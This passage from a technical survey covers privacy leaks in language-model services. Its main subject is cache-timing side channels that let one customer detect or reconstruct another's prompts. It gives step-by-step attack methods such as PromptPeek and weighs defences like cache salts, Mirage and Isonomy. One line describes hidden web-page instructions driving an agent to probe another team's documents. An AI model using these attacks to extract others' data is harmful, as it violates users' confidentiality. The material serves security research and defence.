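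Unlinking sessions should protect more against profiling, since joining four tasks raised the attacker's score from 26.25% to 32.77%, but nobody has tested this defence either. Agents would have to stop sending lasting identifiers or change them often, and it can't work when the user has to log in. Yao and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could forward calls without revealing who made them. The tool provider would still see the request, and the intermediary would become a global observer.

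An agent could also send decoy calls. Yao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about HIV medication. If the agent also requests help with a popular-science article on HIV, the provider might take the user for a medical professional, though it would still see that the requests are about HIV. Yao and colleagues didn't test the idea. The closest evidence comes from Jeong and colleagues, whose decoys made research questions harder to reconstruct from website visits. Decoy tool calls have extra drawbacks because many providers charge for each call and an agent can't safely send a fake payment or booking.

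### Encrypted tools, local tools and rules

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so a provider could in principle answer a request without reading it. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) describes a document search that works this way. The user's software encrypts a numerical representation of the query, and the search server finds matching documents without learning the query or which documents it selected. The server that runs the language model holds the key, so the user must still trust it. The method suits searches of a fixed collection, but it is far too slow for a tool that is itself a language model. According to *LLM-Redactor* (2026), running a full model on encrypted data takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as long. Even if the request were encrypted, a specialised tool's name would still suggest what the user wants.

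Running a tool on the user's own computer removes the outside tool provider, as long as the tool doesn't contact anyone else. This suits calculators, document readers and searches of files the firm already holds, but it doesn't work for live share prices or bookings. If the agent's model runs in the cloud, the model's provider still receives the tool's arguments and results.

The remaining protection is a set of rules for providers that list tools in the main directories. Anthropic forbids them to collect conversation data that they don't need, even for logging. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid them to infer the full chat log, and allow behavioural profiling only with disclosure and user control. These rules give providers a reason to comply, but a semi-honest provider analyses its logs on its own machines, where OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to notice. OpenAI also lets a tool request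 a brief statement of the user's intent when this clearly improves the result, and a provider that receives one has little left to infer.

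## What can one customer learn about another through a shared cache?

Another customer of the law firm's AI provider can only send its own prompts and time the replies. It can learn something about other customers from those times if the provider shares a prefix cache among all its customers.

### How a stored prompt speeds up the next one

The results a model computes for each token in a prompt depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same opening therefore produce the same results until their wording differs, so a server can store the results for the opening and reuse them.

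Most servers store the results in blocks. The open-source program vLLM uses blocks of 16 tokens, while DeepSeek used 64 and OpenAI 128, according to Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*. The server finds a block by its cache key, which it can calculate from the block's tokens and the key of the block before:

$$k_i = \text{hash}(k_{i-1}, b_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is the text of block $i$, and the hash function turns any input into a short code that is almost certainly unique. Each key depends on the previous one, so the third block can match only if the first two do. The server reuses blocks in order until it reaches a key it does not have, then computes the rest.

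Suppose a block holds four tokens, and the associate has just sent a prompt that begins "Review the merger agreement between Norvane Marine". The trader then sends three prompts to the same service, each with a different opening.

| The trader's prompt, divided into blocks | Blocks reused |
|---|---|
| Review the merger agreement / between Norvane Marine | 2 |
| Review the merger agreement / between Calder Shipping Group | 1 |
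| Please review the merger / agreement between Norvane | 0 |

The third prompt has nearly the same words as the associate's, but one extra word at the start prevents any reuse. A different cache salt for each customer would also prevent reuse for all three prompts.

Each reused block shortens the time to first token. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 0.45 milliseconds to process an uncached token and almost no time for a cached one. Reusing a 16-token block therefore saves about 7 milliseconds, which network delays can easily hide, but reusing a 2,000-token contract saves about 0.9 seconds.

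Only the trader's first attempt with a given text is informative, because the server then stores the trader's own copy, and a second reply could be fast even if no other customer had sent the text. The trader also has to try before the other customer's copy expires. Zheng and colleagues list cache lifetimes of five minutes for Anthropic, five to ten minutes for OpenAI, and hours to days for DeepSeek.

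### Checking for a known document

An attacker who already has a document needs only one probe to test whether someone else has sent it, and a long document gives a large time difference. Song and colleagues built an application that summarises PDF files with DeepSeek's model. They give the example of a law firm whose use of such a service could reveal its role in a merger before the news is public.

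The victim uploaded 100 documents from a list of 200, each roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long. The attacker then submitted all 200 and counted any reply that began within two seconds as a hit. To measure false alarms, the researchers repeated the test after the victim uploaded 100 documents that were not on the list. They report an average accuracy of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the firm had sent only one of the 200 documents, a trader using this method would still get about ten false alarms.

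DeepSeek kept each account's cache separate, but this did not protect the application's users, because the application sent everyone's documents through its developer's single account. Gateway companies, which relay requests to several providers, can create the same problem. A vulnerability database run by Promptfoo, a company that makes security tests for AI applications, lists a study, *KeyPooling*, that found cache reuse between customers in five gateway set-ups. The researchers had deliberately pooled the customers in all five, so the result shows this can happen but not how common it is.

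A hit reveals more about an organisation when fewer others might have sent the same text. A hit on an application's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer puts before every question, would show that someone had just used that application. A hit on the law firm's own template for confidentiality agreements would suggest that the firm, or someone negotiating with it, was starting a deal. A hit on a draft merger contract would reveal even more, because only the parties and their advisers should have the draft.

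But an outsider like the trader doesn't have the draft. The trader could test public documents instead, such as Norvane Marine's annual report. Any investor might have sent that report, so one hit would mean little. Hits on the report, the bond prospectus and the company's articles within the same few minutes would be more suggestive, but the cache still would not show who had sent them.

### Guessing a text the attacker has never seen

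To reconstruct an unknown prompt, an attacker has to guess its tokens in order, each from a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000 tokens. Each correct guess saves less than a millisecond in the estimate above. If the server matches only whole blocks of 16 tokens, the attacker has to guess all 16 before the response gets any faster. Because a hit requires an exact match from the beginning, one wrong token prevents every later token from matching. An attacker who guessed each token correctly 99% of the time would get through 100 tokens without a mistake in about 37% of attempts, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

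Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, avoided measuring such small time differences. Their attack, PromptPeek, uses the order in which replies arrive from SGLang, an open-source server program that can match single tokens. With the scheduling rule they studied, SGLang first serves the waiting prompts whose openings have the longest match in the cache. The attack recovers one token at a time:

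1. A model on the attacker's machine suggests likely next tokens, and the attacker makes a candidate prompt from each.
2. The attacker sends the candidates between two batches of identical dummy prompts, which end in a very unlikely token. The first batch keeps the server busy, so the candidates have to queue.
3. The server has by then stored the dummy text, so the waiting dummies match the cache to their last token. A wrong candidate matches one token fewer and drops behind them.
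4. A correct candidate matches the victim's prompt to its last token too, so it keeps its place between the two batches. The attacker adds its token to the reconstruction and starts again.

Wu and colleagues tested an attack on a simulated service with one graphics card. They report an average success rate of 95% when the attacker had no background knowledge. When the attacker knew the template, the attack recovered all or part of the user's input 99% of the time. In one case, it found a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

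Song and colleagues used timing on SGLang to recover a chatbot's system prompt. A system prompt is easier to attack than a user's question because the attacker can make the chatbot send it again at any time. The researchers cleared the cache between measurements by sending about 15 unrelated prompts. With ten measurements per token, they recognised 99% of cached tokens with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

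The attack's reported recovery accuracy of 89% applies to individual tokens, not whole prompts. The attack was tried on 200 system prompts. In the 100 where it did best, it recovered fewer than 12 tokens on average, and the longest recovery was 81 tokens. Each recovered token took about 111 requests. The main obstacle was the guessing model, which often failed to suggest the right token within the 80 attempts allowed.

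That obstacle has since become smaller. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the guessing model on public text from the victim's field, then further on "hard tokens", the specialist terms it still ranked as unlikely, because these tend to be sensitive. The table gives the average number of requests per recovered token for a small model with 3 billion parameters.

| Victim's prompts | No extra training | Trained on the right field | Also trained on hard tokens | Trained on finance by mistake |
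|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 42 | 26 | 22 | 52 |
| Biomedical research questions (PubMedQA) | 629 | 221 | 209 | 967 |
| Financial questions (FinanceBench) | 241 | 21 | 19 | Does not apply |

The paper's headline figure, a 12.48-fold reduction, is the fall from 241 to 19 on financial questions. Ordinary training on the right field achieved most of this, and the new method added little. That makes the result more worrying, because any attacker with a collection of similar documents can do the ordinary training. With a limit of 1,000 requests per prompt, the attack's success rate on financial questions rose from 2% to 90%. An attacker who guessed the wrong field did worse than one who did no training, as the last column shows.

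Wang and colleagues also used SGLang's reply order, on a server they controlled. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to extract prompts from commercial services through timing, with less success. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and repeating a measurement did not help because the first attempt had already put their own text in the cache. They do not rule out a better attack, particularly on a known template with blanks for personal details.

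*InputSnatch* attacked a template of this kind, a medical form on a vLLM server. The form had six fields, including age, previous illnesses and symptoms, and it padded the longer entries to a fixed length, so the attacker knew where each field began. The attack guessed one field at a time, using the fields it had already recovered to choose likely entries for the next. It recovered the exact illness 62% of the time but the exact symptoms only 13.5% of the time. Half of the test forms came from the same collection of patient conversations that the attack had learned from, which probably raised these rates.

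The takeover prompt might follow a template. If the firm's research tool always began with the same instructions and then named the target, a trader with access to the tool could try every listed shipping company in turn. But caching one name saves very little processing time, so a correct guess would be hard to detect. On a service that caches in 128-token blocks, the trader would also have to guess the words around the name.

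### Caches that match by meaning

A semantic cache stores complete answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. It turns each question into a vector and compares that vector with those of earlier questions. If the similarity exceeds a threshold (0.8 by default in the open-source program GPTCache), the user gets the stored answer within milliseconds, while a new answer can take several seconds.

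An attacker therefore does not need the victim's exact words. If the associate had asked which approvals a takeover of Norvane Marine would need, the trader might get an instant answer to "Which regulators must agree to a sale of Norvane Marine?" The trader would also be reading an answer written for the associate, and its content could reveal more than its speed.

Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could learn that someone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. One probe detected 81.4% of such questions, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%. With five probes, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6%, but that includes questions on unrelated subjects, which almost never caused false alarms. The rate was 15.2% when the victim had asked about the same person with a different illness. The trader could make a similar mistake if another lawyer had asked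 about Norvane Marine's employment contracts.

Zheng and colleagues attacked a legal advice service with a semantic cache and recovered the meaning of 43% to 100% of questions, depending on the type. These attacks recover only the gist, and they work only where customers share the cache.

### Which commercial services shared their caches

The clearest evidence about real services comes from the audit that Gu and colleagues carried out in September and October 2024. They tested 17 providers with prompts of 5,000 random letters, so that no other customer could have sent the same text. For each test they timed 250 prompts that should miss the cache and 250 that should hit it because another of their accounts had just sent the same opening. They then compared the two sets of times with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two distributions:

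$$D = \max_t \left[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right]$$

$F(t)$ is the share of replies that have begun by time $t$. If 60% of the expected hits but only 20% of the misses have begun within half a second, the gap at half a second is 0.4. Without caching, both sets come from the same distribution, so $D$, the largest such gap, should be small. Gu and colleagues counted caching as detected only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings in each set, the gap must be at least about 0.28.

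The researchers tested for cache sharing between two requests from the same account, then between different accounts in one organisation, and then between unrelated customers. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared a cache only within an organisation, as its documentation said.

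For OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for searching. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organisation. Sharing in the embedding caches was detectable only after the supposed victim had sent 25 identical requests, probably because the providers spread requests over several servers with separate caches. An associate who sent a contract once would have been much harder to detect.

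An audit with hundreds of timings can also detect a difference too small for an attacker to detect with one probe. Gu and colleagues therefore measured how well single timings separated hits from misses. The area under the precision-recall curve was around 0.8 for most services, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An attacker could be nearly certain that the fastest replies were hits but would miss many other hits. Performance was stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance as prompts got shorter.

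A timing test could miss a cache that existed. DeepSeek reported in its replies how many tokens had come from its cache, yet Gu and colleagues found no measurable difference in speed. Song and colleagues did find one, perhaps because their documents were two to five times as long.

Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper appeared. The audit therefore describes the services as they were in late 2024, and a customer would need to repeat it to learn what a provider does now.

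### What happens when the server is busy

Most of the attacks above ran on quiet or simulated servers. On a real service, other customers' requests change the waiting time too. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this effect on a working vLLM server with real users. The server ran a model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU. Abu Bakar compared uncached and cached requests using Cohen's $d$, the difference between their average times divided by the typical variation:

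$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{miss}} - \bar{x}_{\text{hit}}}{s}$$

With only the real users' traffic, $d$ was 0.78, and the cached request was faster in 79% of pairs. Abu Bakar then added programs that sent requests continuously. With two programs, $d$ fell to 0.21, and the cached request was faster in 63% of pairs. With eight, $d$ was 0.08, but the drop from 0.21 was too small to distinguish from chance.

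A second experiment varied how much of each probe's duration overlapped with the added traffic. The table includes AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of a majority vote over nine pairs of probes.

| Overlap with added traffic | AUROC | One pair correct | Nine pairs correct |
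|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| 39% | 0.564 | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| 61% | 0.531 | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| 75% | 0.552 | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| Nearly 100% | 0.574 | 58.4% | 69.9% |

The signal was weakest at medium load and recovered slightly when the server was constantly busy. Abu Bakar suggests that intermittent traffic may slow only one request in a pair, while constant traffic slows both. In support of this, the signal's reliability followed changes in the number of simultaneous requests more closely than it followed the overlap.

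The nine-pair figures come from a formula that treats every pair as independent. An attacker looking for someone else's text would struggle to get independent pairs, because the first probe stores the text in the cache. However, the server accepted at most 4,096 tokens, so the experiment does not show how well the signal from a very long document would survive. The drop also appeared on a vLLM setup with two GPUs, where $d$ fell from 3.42 to 0.51. Tests with SGLang were inconclusive.

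*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes a defence, likewise found that hits and misses became nearly indistinguishable under heavy load. In its tests, the time difference between them grew with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model. It was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters but clear for one with 70 billion, even with shorter openings. The difference was smaller on a newer H100 GPU than on an older A100, because the H100 computed uncached text faster.

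Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size on Fireworks's commercial service, possibly because providers run larger models on more GPUs, which would offset the extra computation.

Heavy traffic also fills the cache's memory, so the server may delete the victim's text before the attacker can test for it. But Abu Bakar warns against relying on a busy server for protection, because an attacker can wait for a quiet period. How long the trader could wait would depend on how long the provider keeps cached text. A contract sent at noon would be gone from a five-minute cache long before evening, but it might still be in one that keeps text for days.

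## Can cached work be shared between customers without revealing what they sent?

A provider can stop customers from reusing each other's cached text, let them reuse only text that seems harmless, or let them reuse everything and disguise the faster replies. Separate caches prevent leaks between accounts but repeat a lot of computation. The other two approaches save that computation but leak more than their designers claimed.

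### A separate cache for each customer

The server mixes a cache salt into the key of the first block, which changes every later key too. If the associate and the trader send the same contract with different salts, none of their keys match. The trader's reply then takes as long as if the associate had sent nothing.

vLLM added an optional salt after a public vulnerability report, but it still shares its cache by default. Commercial providers draw the boundary in different places. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI separates organisations, Microsoft's Azure separates subscriptions, and Anthropic recently narrowed its boundary from the organisation to the workspace.

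*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) proposes KVGov, which computes each salt from the customer's verified identity and a secret on the server, so a customer can't obtain anyone else's salt. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation, but the protection follows from the way the keys work. Salts don't protect semantic caches, because those match questions by similarity of meaning, which a salt doesn't change. The provider has to divide those caches by customer instead.

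Giving each account its own cache reduces throughput more when customers' prompts have more in common. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, compared separate caches with a fully shared one. Separate caches kept 94.5% of the shared cache's throughput when users mostly continued their own conversations, but only 80.2% when more of the reuse came from documents that several accounts had sent.

KVGov can also apply the salt only from the point where prompts start to differ, which requires less computation. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens of standard instructions and 119 private tokens. The server reuses the instructions and computes only the last 8 of 133 blocks. Addagada estimates that the reply would start after 41 milliseconds, compared with 33 if everything were cached and 150 if nothing were, so customers would keep 93% of the time saved by caching. With 1,500 shared tokens, they would keep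 63%.

Addagada argues that the shared instructions reveal nothing because they are the same for everyone. That argument is reasonable for a template that thousands of customers use, but riskier to rely on for instructions that only the law firm's research tool uses, because a cache hit would point to the firm.

### Sharing only what seems harmless

SafeKV keeps every new block of cached work private until a detector clears it for sharing. The original code was not public, so Pennas and colleagues built their own version. It applies rules for 34 categories of sensitive information, then uses a small language model to check prompts the rules can't settle, and the main model as a last resort. The rules took about 7 milliseconds per prompt, the small model 1.8 seconds and the main model 4.5 seconds. Other customers can't reuse the block during these checks.

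This version protected about 97% of prompts. It missed details that identify someone only in context, such as "I work in the only bakery in the city". A draft merger agreement might be even harder to catch, because company names and contract terms are not personal information.

CachePrune also shares only text that it classifies as not sensitive. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) points out that even CachePrune's strictest setting shares documents that an application retrieves to answer a question. The user's own words stay private, but the choice of documents depends on the question and may reveal it.

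CacheSolidarity, a system designed by Pennas and colleagues, tracks how customers reuse cached blocks, not what the blocks contain. It records which customer created each block and flags the block when a second customer reuses it. Other customers can still reuse text up to the flag, but beyond it they can reuse only their own. This interrupts an attacker who is guessing a prompt piece by piece. Compared with separate caches, CacheSolidarity increased cache reuse by up to 70% and cut response times by up to 30%.

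CacheSolidarity's weakness is that it lets the first guess through. Pennas and colleagues estimate that an attacker could recover the secret on the first try in about 3% of prompts. But they used a language model to guess missing words, and the trader may already have the text of Norvane Marine's annual report. In that case, one probe is enough to find out whether anyone has sent it.

Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity with the attack described below. They measured the attacker's advantage, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, so guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. They detected the first reuse with an advantage of 0.98. The flags also leaked information, because their positions depend on what other customers have sent.

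### Disguising the hit

Mirage lets all customers share one cache and delays replies when someone appears to be guessing. It counts how many different continuations each customer tries after a sensitive opening. The first continuation gets a normal, fast reply. A second soon afterwards triggers delays that make every reply look like a cache miss. The delays end once the customer has stopped guessing for about 138 seconds.

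Mirage aims for a delay longer than about 97% of recent misses would take. It delays every token in the reply by the same amount, because delaying only the first would release the next few in a burst that an attacker could detect. *Mirage* reports that an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds to start, that requests during an attack took 418, and that the attacker's remaining advantage was about 0.06. The last figure may be too low for larger models. On a model with 14 billion parameters, a classifier that used the timing of the whole reply scored up to 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and up to 0.98 on an undefended server.

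The same paper compared several defences using 64 customers whose prompts all began with the same sensitive text. The table gives the time to first token in milliseconds.

| Defence | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 542 |
| Mirage | 91 | 611 |
| SafeKV | 88 | 1,777 |
| Separate caches | 88 | 1,858 |

Separation had almost no effect on performance at the lower request rate. At the higher rate, the repeated computation used up the server's capacity and requests had to queue. This workload favours Mirage because every customer could reuse the same cached text.

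Isonomy, which Sun and Xiao published in November 2026, delays the response to a cache hit only until it would have been ready without the hit. This is harder in a cluster of servers, because the system that distributes requests tends to send each one to a server that already holds its text, and without the hit the request might have joined a different queue. Isonomy therefore works out which server would have handled the request and when that server would have finished.

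It can do this by prediction, or by putting a placeholder in the other server's queue and filling it with useful work where possible. With eight servers, the estimated advantage was at most 0.07 for both methods, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. The prediction method kept about 98% of the throughput of a fully shared cache in a test on two servers, and delayed cache hits by 340 milliseconds on average. The placeholder method was slower than separate account caches because the server often had no suitable work to fill the placeholder.

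### Where the saved time goes

Sun and Xiao show in *Where the Savings Go* that disguising the reply to a request that hits the cache is not enough to hide the hit, because the requests waiting behind it also finish earlier. Most servers work in steps, processing a limited number of tokens in each. They take requests in order of arrival and never idle while requests are waiting.

In this example, a server can process four units of work per step. The trader's request, P, contains four units of suspected text and one unit of new text. Seven one-unit requests, A to G, wait behind it.

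| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the cache | P, A, B, C | D, E, F, G | Nothing left to do |
| Text not in the cache | First four units of P | Last unit of P, A, B, C | D, E, F, G |

The cache hit on P saves one step of work, so each of the seven waiting requests, A to G, finishes a full step earlier. If the trader also sent A to G, their timing reveals the hit even if the server holds back the reply to P. A defence that delays only hits doesn't delay them, because they contain unrelated text and hit nothing.

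On an idle vLLM server running a model with 8 billion parameters, a cache hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Even when Sun and Xiao assumed a perfect disguise, so that the reply to P revealed nothing, the other requests gave an observer an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

Random delays help little unless they are long. KVGov's optional noise, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, left an advantage of about 0.99 at up to half load. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, the provider would have to delay every reply by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on how long the cache hit is and how the requests are arranged.

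### Why a busy server may not hide it

Sun and Xiao repeated the attack while replaying real traffic recorded on Microsoft's Azure service. On one server running at up to half its capacity, a single attempt detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. In an earlier run, before they corrected a flaw in the design, the advantage on 256-token texts was between 0.50 and 0.94.

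The two studies measured different signals, so this result need not contradict Abu Bakar's finding that other customers' traffic destroys the timing signal. Abu Bakar timed the reply to the probe itself. Sun and Xiao also saw that signal fade. For a 1,024-token text at a quarter or half load, it gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. In one run, a cache hit changed the typical reply time by only 1 to 16 milliseconds, while queueing made reply times vary by 43 to 91 milliseconds. The new attack compares the attacker's own requests with one another. They all wait in the same queue, so most of the delay affects them equally and cancels out.

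The difference matters for CacheSolidarity, which can turn off its protection when traffic makes hits and misses look alike. It judges whether they look alike from the time to first token, so it might turn off protection while the requests behind a hit still reveal that hit. Sun and Xiao couldn't test this because the public code doesn't include the feature that turns protection off.

The attack has several limits:

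- At three-quarters load, the advantage varied between 0.66 and 0.98, and the server had often deleted the victim's text to free memory.
- A model with 70 billion parameters gave an advantage of only about 0.45 at half load, largely for the same reason.
- When four servers took requests in turn, one attempt at a 1,024-token text gave at most 0.11, because it usually reached the wrong server. Honest customers lose most of the benefit of caching in that arrangement too.
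- The attacker must already have the text. The attack confirms that someone sent it recently but does not reconstruct unknown prompts.
- Sun and Xiao did not attack any commercial service.

Rarely cached texts also remain difficult to confirm. The false-alarm rate was below 0.61%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, at least 62% of positive answers are right if one suspected text in 100 is in the cache, but the guaranteed share falls to 14% if only one in 1,000 is.

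### Why a visible benefit is also a leak

Sun and Xiao also prove a limit that does not depend on how the defence works. They define the leakage $\varepsilon$ as the largest advantage that customers within normal rate limits could have in detecting whether another account sent a given text. If $k$ other accounts have sent or stored the text, a customer's average gain from their copies satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le R \cdot k \cdot \varepsilon$$

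where $R$ is the size of the range within which the benefit can vary. Suppose replies always start within two seconds, so $R$ is 2. If five other customers have sent Norvane Marine's annual report and the leakage is 0.01, sharing their copies can save a customer at most 2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.1 seconds on average. If the leakage is zero, so is the gain. The provider can still save computation, but no customer within the rate limits benefits from it.

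The proof treats an ordinary customer as a possible attacker, since both see the same things. If we replace the report in one other account's requests with random text of the same length, what the customer sees can change by at most $\varepsilon$, because a larger change would let the customer detect the report. Replacing it in the remaining four accounts, one at a time, adds at most $\varepsilon$ each time, for a total of at most $5\varepsilon$. After these replacements, nobody else has sent the report, so sharing it can't help the customer. Any benefit from sharing has to show up in what the customer sees, so it can't have been larger than a change of $5\varepsilon$ allows.

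The proof requires the customer to stay within the rate limits assumed for an attacker. It also requires that the other accounts don't reveal the text in some other way, for example by sending different follow-up requests depending on the answer, and that computing time doesn't depend on the meaning of the text, which excludes mixture-of-experts models. The definition measures worst-case leakage, so a provider can't meet it by being busy most of the time.

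The limit is not very informative for popular text. With 1,000 other accounts and a leakage of 0.01, it allows a gain of 20 seconds, when only two seconds are available. It matters most for text that few customers share, which is also the text most likely to be confidential.

A single server can, in principle, share cached work without leaking anything. It skips the cached work but releases every customer's replies when they would have been ready without sharing. The provider gets idle computing time, which may save electricity. But the provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a small pause to every step that might contain a cache hit. Sun and Xiao estimate that, on a fully loaded server, these pauses could cancel the saving from one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

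### What this means for Mirage and Isonomy

The first time an ordinary customer uses someone else's sensitive text, Mirage returns a reply in 150 milliseconds instead of 417. By the theorem, this visible time saving also leaks information. *Mirage* claims to protect against attackers who need many guesses to reconstruct a secret, not to hide everything about the first attempt, and the trader with the annual report needs only one guess. A provider can prevent this leak by delaying replies to all sensitive prompts from the start, but then honest customers lose the faster reply.

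Even with that setting, the guarantee covers only the replies Mirage delays. Mirage doesn't change the server's schedule, so requests behind a hit still finish early. Sun and Xiao did not attack Mirage, but their test of a perfect disguise suggests the attack would work. Mirage might resist it if the trader's other requests also counted as sensitive guesses, because it would then delay the replies to those too.

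Isonomy also leaves the waiting requests unprotected, but Sun and Xiao explicitly require the service to be so large that no customer can notice the work done for another. To check whether such services exist, they sent either a very long prompt or a 64-token one to the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and timed short requests sent just after it. The prompt's own reply time revealed its length with an advantage of 0.79 to almost 1. The timing of the short requests revealed nothing measurable, with an advantage of at most 0.037 at 95% confidence. A cache hit should disturb other requests less than a long prompt does, and Sun and Xiao calculate that the advantage in detecting a hit this way is at most 0.074.

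Isonomy's protection is therefore plausible on the services tested. But the tests covered only one model from each company, and a provider that runs a model on a few machines might well fail them. The result is also compatible with the theorem, because although Isonomy's extra capacity can shorten the queue for everyone, each customer's benefit comes from many other accounts, none of which has to contribute a detectable amount.

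### When many people share one account

Giving each account its own salt doesn't protect people who share an account, such as a reseller's users, from each other. A trader who used the same reseller as the law firm could still test for the firm's documents.

The provider can't fix this alone, because it doesn't know who the reseller's users are. Sun and Xiao recommend that the reseller send a separate key for each user, which the provider uses as the salt. vLLM, SGLang and the hosting company Fireworks already accept such a key with each request. But dividing the cache more finely reduces reuse, so a reseller that pays less for cached tokens has a reason to keep its users in one shared cache.

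The same problem can arise inside the law firm. Teams that must not see each other's work may share one account, and instructions hidden in a web page could make one team's agent probe for the other team's documents. Isonomy isolates every request by default for this reason, and lets users opt into sharing within a group. The firm could also use a different salt for each client's case, and might lose little speed by doing so. In Sun and Xiao's synthetic workload, which was built around users continuing their own conversations, 89% of the reusable text came from the same conversation.

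## How well would these attacks work outside the laboratory?

Most conversations on a real network have nothing to do with what an eavesdropper is looking for. Even a very accurate classifier can therefore raise more false alarms than correct ones, because a small fraction of the irrelevant conversations can outnumber all the relevant ones.

### One conversation in ten thousand

If there are $N$ ordinary conversations for each one on the target topic, then

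$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + N f}$$

Here $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. Suppose $N$ is 10,000 and the classifier catches a fifth of the target conversations. With a false-alarm rate of one in 50,000, it makes 0.2 correct detections and 0.2 false alarms for each target conversation, so its precision is 50%. A rate of one in 1,000 would look excellent in most laboratory tests, but it would reduce precision to 2%.

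McDonald and Bar Or used the same ratio for their most striking claim. For 17 of their 28 models, they project that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the conversations about money laundering with 100% precision. In a summary on Microsoft's website, they raise the upper figure to 50%, which eight of the models reached.

How much this means depends on the number of ordinary conversations in the test, which the paper doesn't give. McDonald and Bar Or collected up to 11,716 for each model. Their description, read literally, assigns all of them to training and validation, but the results suggest that about a fifth were used for testing. Four models have a projected precision of exactly 10.5% at 50% recall, and four have exactly 2.3% at 10% recall. The formula gives both figures if the classifier raised one false alarm in about 2,343 ordinary conversations, which is a fifth of 11,716.

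On a test of that size, one false alarm corresponds to 4.3 false alarms per target conversation at a ratio of 10,000 to one. At 20% recall, the projected precision is therefore 100% with no false alarms and 4.5% with one, with no possible value in between. The 17 models with perfect precision are those whose classifier raised no false alarms at the chosen setting.

Such a result can be judged quickly with the rule of three. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ conversations is $(1-f)^n$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about $3/n$. A test with no false alarms therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about $3/n$. The table applies this rule to a classifier with 20% recall at 10,000 to one.

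| Ordinary conversations tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Lowest plausible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2,343 (the probable size of the test) | 1 in 781 | 1.5% |
| 11,716 (all those collected for one model) | 1 in 3,905 | 7% |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 50% |
| 1,350,000 | 1 in 450,000 | 90% |

The true precision could be close to 100%, but the data are also consistent with 1.5%. The same problem affects the comparison between the two hosts of GPT-4o mini. At 10% recall, the projection of 42 false alarms for every correct one on Microsoft's servers corresponds to a single false alarm in the test. At 50% recall, the figures imply about 30 false alarms on Microsoft's servers and none on OpenAI's, so the two services probably did differ, but it is unclear by how much.

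McDonald and Bar Or warn that they are extrapolating and that readers should interpret the projections conservatively, but they add that the consistency across models suggests a genuine risk. That consistency is some evidence, but they drew the ordinary questions for every model from the same Quora collection, so any gap in it would inflate all 17 results. Their extended collection for GPT-4o included roughly 109,000 ordinary recordings, enough for a much tighter estimate, but they report only AUPRC for it.

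They also call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could do, partly because an attacker could build better classifiers or watch the same person repeatedly. To see how much repeated watching could help, suppose one person in 10,000 asks about the topic in each of ten conversations, and the classifier has 20% recall and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. An eavesdropper who acts only on people with at least two flagged conversations would catch 62% of the targets and wrongly suspect about one in 22,000 other people. Precision would be 58%, compared with 2% if the eavesdropper saw only one conversation per person.

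This assumes that false alarms occur at random. A bank's compliance officer, who asks about subjects close to the target topic all day, would trigger them repeatedly. McDonald and Bar Or also acknowledge that varied traffic and network noise may weaken the attack, so "lower bound" is too strong a term.

If 20 of 1,000 sessions are relevant, as in the trader's much easier case, a false-alarm rate of one in 781 would still give 76% precision at 20% recall. But the law firm's other legal work would probably cause more false alarms than the Quora questions did.

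### What website fingerprinting learned from real users

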